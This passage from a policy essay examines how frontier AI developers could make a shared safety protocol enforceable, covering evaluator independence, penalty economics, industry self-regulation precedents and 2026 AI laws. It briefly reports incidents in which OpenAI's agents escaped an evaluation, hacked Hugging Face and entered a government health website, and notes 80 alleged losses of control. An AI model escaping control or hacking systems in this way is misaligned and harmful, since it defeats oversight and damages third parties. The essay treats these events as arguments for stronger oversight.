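Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the work may still want the contract renewed. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The revenue-based fee for outside reviews could supply such a pool, so no evaluator would depend on one company's approval.

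Evaluators can have conflicts of interest other than money. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September saying that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire would be a difficult case under the condition on other business, because its work for OpenAI resembles a consulting contract. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A ban on takeover talks during an assessment and for a year afterwards would reduce an evaluator's temptation to please a possible buyer.

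Developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on site. It has good reasons to screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but a developer that can choose freely can avoid the toughest evaluator. Suppose five qualified evaluators would catch a certain breach 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 50% of the time. An evaluator assigned at random would catch it 74% of the time, but a developer that picked the weakest would be caught only 50% of the time. Members could therefore assign evaluators at random and let a developer reject one only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest.

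There may be too few qualified people for this. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and placing six at each of five developers would take 30 of them. Using several organisations would ease the shortage and address Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's concern about a handful of entities controlling oversight. Government licensing might help too, but new evaluators need time to learn how a frontier developer works. An organisation that serves two rivals must also keep each one's secrets from the other. At Anthropic, METR does this by keeping the embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

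Control over publication was a sticking point in the negotiations. NDTV reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. Under Anthropic's three-tier system, only evaluators in the lowest tier, who do narrow investigations, need approval to publish. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

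Members of a shared protocol need less detail than researchers do, because they mainly have to know whether each promise was kept. They could agree on this rule:

For each of the five promises, the evaluator tells every member whether it has confirmed compliance, found a breach or reached no conclusion. It also lists the types of evidence it requested but did not receive. The developer may remove trade secrets from the published reasons but may not change the evaluator's result. If the developer withholds requested evidence about a promise for 30 days, it may not rely on that promise in a safety case.

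The last sentence matters most when a developer has a legitimate secret. The developer can keep it, but then has to support the release with other evidence or accept a narrower release.

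## Making a breach costly

If the evaluator tells every member that a developer launched a model without running the agreed tests, but that developer keeps its customers and profits, the others have good reason to skip the tests too. Members therefore need to agree in advance on the penalty for a breach and who can impose it.

### Promises without penalties

The Seoul commitments included no penalty for missing their deadline. Ten months after it passed, METR counted only twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories. The public could see which companies were late, but the commitments gave nobody the power to act.

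Compliance with an earlier set of promises has been recorded in more detail. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

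A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't measure how often companies broke their promises. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and only one of the eight was a promise to report publicly, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise or ignored it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, perhaps because the industry body raises standards or because large developers publish more about everything. The scores also can't show whether the commitments led any company to do something it would not have done anyway.

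California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turns some of these promises into legal duties. Since January 2026, large developers have had to follow the safety frameworks they publish and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The first public dispute came within weeks, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cyber ability. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken the law by launching the model without these safeguards.

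OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. It also called the wording of its own rule ambiguous. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified the rule before the launch.

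OpenAI's reading may well be sincere, but the company had written the rule, interpreted it and designed the test for the exception, so a breach would have been hard to prove. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. A shared protocol should name someone outside the company to decide, before release, what a disputed clause means, and the stricter reading should apply until that person decides.

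### Self-regulation in other industries

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership but did not effectively punish companies that ignored it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made its members pollute less. They used American government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity, to estimate whether each plant polluted more or less than expected for its size and industry. They then compared members' plants with non-members' over time. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, and after the programme began, members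 improved more slowly than non-members.

The companies chose whether to join, and plants reported their own emissions, so the comparison doesn't prove that joining slowed any company's progress. It is still good evidence against the hope that membership alone raises standards. Membership is most useful to a company with a poor reputation, and keeping it requires little effort if nobody is expelled. The AI developer with the weakest safeguards might be just as keen to sign a protocol without penalties.

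American nuclear operators built a much stronger system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades each plant, then reports the grades privately to the chief executives of all the operators. A poor grade costs an operator money, because the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. Each operator also has a direct interest in the others' safety. By law, all of them must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers, and another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

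Even so, INPO needed a public regulator behind it. According to Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left.

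FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has power over firms because membership is compulsory. American law requires nearly every securities firm that deals with the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, and also ordered it to pay customers about $13 million.

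AI developers have some of the peer exposure that made INPO work, but they lack a common insurer and compulsory membership, and no American regulator licenses their models. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could therefore end up resembling Responsible Care more than FINRA, the body it is patterned on.

### When a breach would still pay

A penalty deters a purely self-interested developer only if the expected cost is greater than the gain. If *G* is the gain from a breach, *F* the penalty and *q* the probability that someone detects the breach, proves it and collects the penalty, a breach pays whenever

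*G* > *q* × *F*.

A hypothetical developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue could earn an extra $300 million by launching eight weeks early. If it has a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the penalty must exceed $600 million for the early launch to lose money on average. The table compares the main options with this gain.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | How fast | Would it exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
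| Publicity | The evaluator, then the press, customers and staff | Days | Rarely, unless large customers or key staff leave |
| Expulsion | The other members | Weeks | Only if customers, insurers or governments insist on membership |
| Contract damages | A court or arbitrator | Months to years | Unlikely once the developer allows for the chance of escaping |
| Loss of cloud access | The cloud provider | Hours to days | Yes, if the developer rents most of its computers |
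| Loss of insurance | The insurer | Usually at the yearly renewal | Only if the developer must have cover to operate |
| Fines | A regulator or court | Usually years | Possibly in the EU, but not under the state AI laws |
| Blocked release | A government or court | Hours to months | Yes, because it removes the gain itself |

Expulsion can even reward a developer that wants to stop delaying its releases, because it ends the duty to delay. Members should therefore take away the offender's membership benefits, such as the right to advertise its membership, but keep its duties in force. The earlier sample clause also lets members suspend their own delays if a breach is not remedied. This removes part of the offender's advantage, but only by letting everyone else release sooner. Members should let their antitrust lawyers decide on any tougher joint action, such as refusing to do business with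 the offender.

Contract damages are meant to compensate for a loss. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum meant to punish, so members could recover roughly the value of the sales they lost to the early launch. If those sales were worth $300 million, a developer with an even chance of not having to pay would still expect to profit. The damages would also not cover the extra danger to the public, who are not parties to the contract. The choice of governing law matters because English law is somewhat more flexible and can uphold a larger sum that protects a legitimate interest in performance.

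Cutting off a developer's cloud access would be a quick and extremely costly penalty, but the companies able to impose it have conflicting interests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google also trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to cut itself off. Insurers are more independent, and they could charge careless developers more, as the nuclear insurer does with poorly run plants. But a very rich developer can do without insurance unless someone requires it, and insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

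A drafter can combine several of these penalties:

Each member pays a deposit when it joins. The evaluator publishes its finding within seven days of confirming a breach. An independent arbitrator estimates what the developer gained, and that amount goes from the deposit to the fund for outside reviews. If the developer concealed the breach, twice the amount goes to the fund. The developer may not advertise its membership until it remedies the breach, but it must still meet its duties.

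Doubling the payment offsets a 50% chance that a member in breach escapes it, and taking the payment from a deposit avoids a long effort to collect it. An American court might strike out the doubling as a penalty. Members would also have to deposit hundreds of millions of dollars each, which a small developer couldn't afford, so each member's deposit should depend on its revenue.

A breach is hardest to deter after a capability jump. If a new model is so much better than its rivals that eight extra weeks on the market are worth $1 billion, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. A deposit that was large enough for the previous model would then fail to deter the release that most needs a delay. A regulator with the right powers is better placed to deal with this because it can stop the launch.

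### What the law can already do

By December 2026, governments could punish some breaches, but few could stop a release.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a model | Punishment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines and orders for general-purpose models available since 2 August 2026 | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
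| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Australia's plan | No draft bill | None announced | "Significant penalties", with no amount stated |

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can act against a dangerous model on the market, but a developer doesn't need its approval before launch. The Code of Practice carries no fines of its own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and that those that don't sign it must show this in another way.

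For the developer in the example, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million. With a 50% chance of being fined, the expected cost is $450 million, more than the $300 million gain. If that chance fell below one in three, the breach would be profitable again. Delay also weakens a fine. A company that earns 20% a year on its money would treat $900 million due in four years as about $434 million today, so with a 50% chance of being fined, the expected cost would be only $217 million. But the cap rises with turnover, so a fast-growing company could face a larger fine by then.

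The American state laws mainly require disclosure. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which Amodei groups with the other two as transparency legislation. These laws can reveal a breach, but their fines are small for a large developer. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so it would take 600 violations to reach the $600 million in the example.

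SB 53 could still help to enforce a shared protocol. Each member could copy the agreed terms into the framework it publishes. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so California's attorney general could then enforce what had been a private promise. A developer could later amend its framework, but it would have to publish and explain the change, so rivals would know. Because companies may publish vaguer promises if they are liable for breaking them, members should agree on the exact wording before publishing.

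The attorney general can also use older laws. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law and another that unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. The court could count many more violations, but the state's other demands matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants court orders forcing the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California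 sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. California had moved fairly quickly by legal standards. A group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI on 4 August that it might have broken state and federal law, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Bonta's subpoena followed in late September. He filed the suit 18 weeks after the attack ended, and by then OpenAI had released Astra.

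On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from independent outsiders, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Such an order would stop a developer before any harm occurred. But a single state judge would decide what counts as adequate protection for a frontier model, probably quickly and without the evidence that an embedded evaluator has.

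The California case may also discourage incident reporting, because OpenAI itself had told the attorney general's office about the 80 incidents that the suit now cites. The state could hardly ignore them, but other developers may conclude that they should report as little as the law allows. Australia is considering a partial remedy. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on using voluntary disclosures against the company that made them. The government has agreed to explore such limits but did not mention them when it announced its safety plan in November, according to Piper Alderman. The sample clause above takes the same approach by charging a developer less when it did not conceal the breach.

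Australia's government announced its plan on the same day it released the findings of a review into how OpenAI's agents had entered a government health website. A new regulator would enforce the rules with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. The six proposed duties for developers include allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly and managing serious risks, but not obtaining approval before a release.

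### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act would give the US government clear power to stop a model. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 with support from Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept independent audits. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

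The bill's coverage of internal use is an advantage, because an order could then reach an evaluation like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. However, the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as with Astra in August, the government may be unable to prove that the model has it. The bill would therefore work best in an emergency that officials can already see. A rule that kept a model off the market until its developer had shown sufficient protection would cover the harder case, in which nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is. Amodei's proposed blocking power is closer to such a rule. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the unexplained order against Fable 5 in June suggests they would be necessary.

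The bill had not become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again in the next one.

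Trahan's version would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Her office says the original plan would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. This matters to a drafter who relies on SB 53, because a federal law could remove California's power to enforce members' published frameworks. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Zhang and colleagues note that such an order generally cannot override state law without an act of Congress.

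Rival proposals would impose other penalties. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after AI systems have caused certain catastrophic incidents, but that would be too late to prevent the first one. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Personal liability could deter an executive who expects the company to pay any fine, but it might make staff afraid to admit mistakes. Other bills would let the victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers.

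Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Safety legislation now has better prospects, but Democrats can't pass it alone. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. To override a veto from Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. A narrower bill on audits and incident reports could attract that support more easily than a general power to block releases. Members of a shared protocol should therefore expect to depend on contracts, state disclosure laws and the EU for at least the first part of 2027. They should also write their terms so that a federal regulator could later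 take over the decision to block a release.
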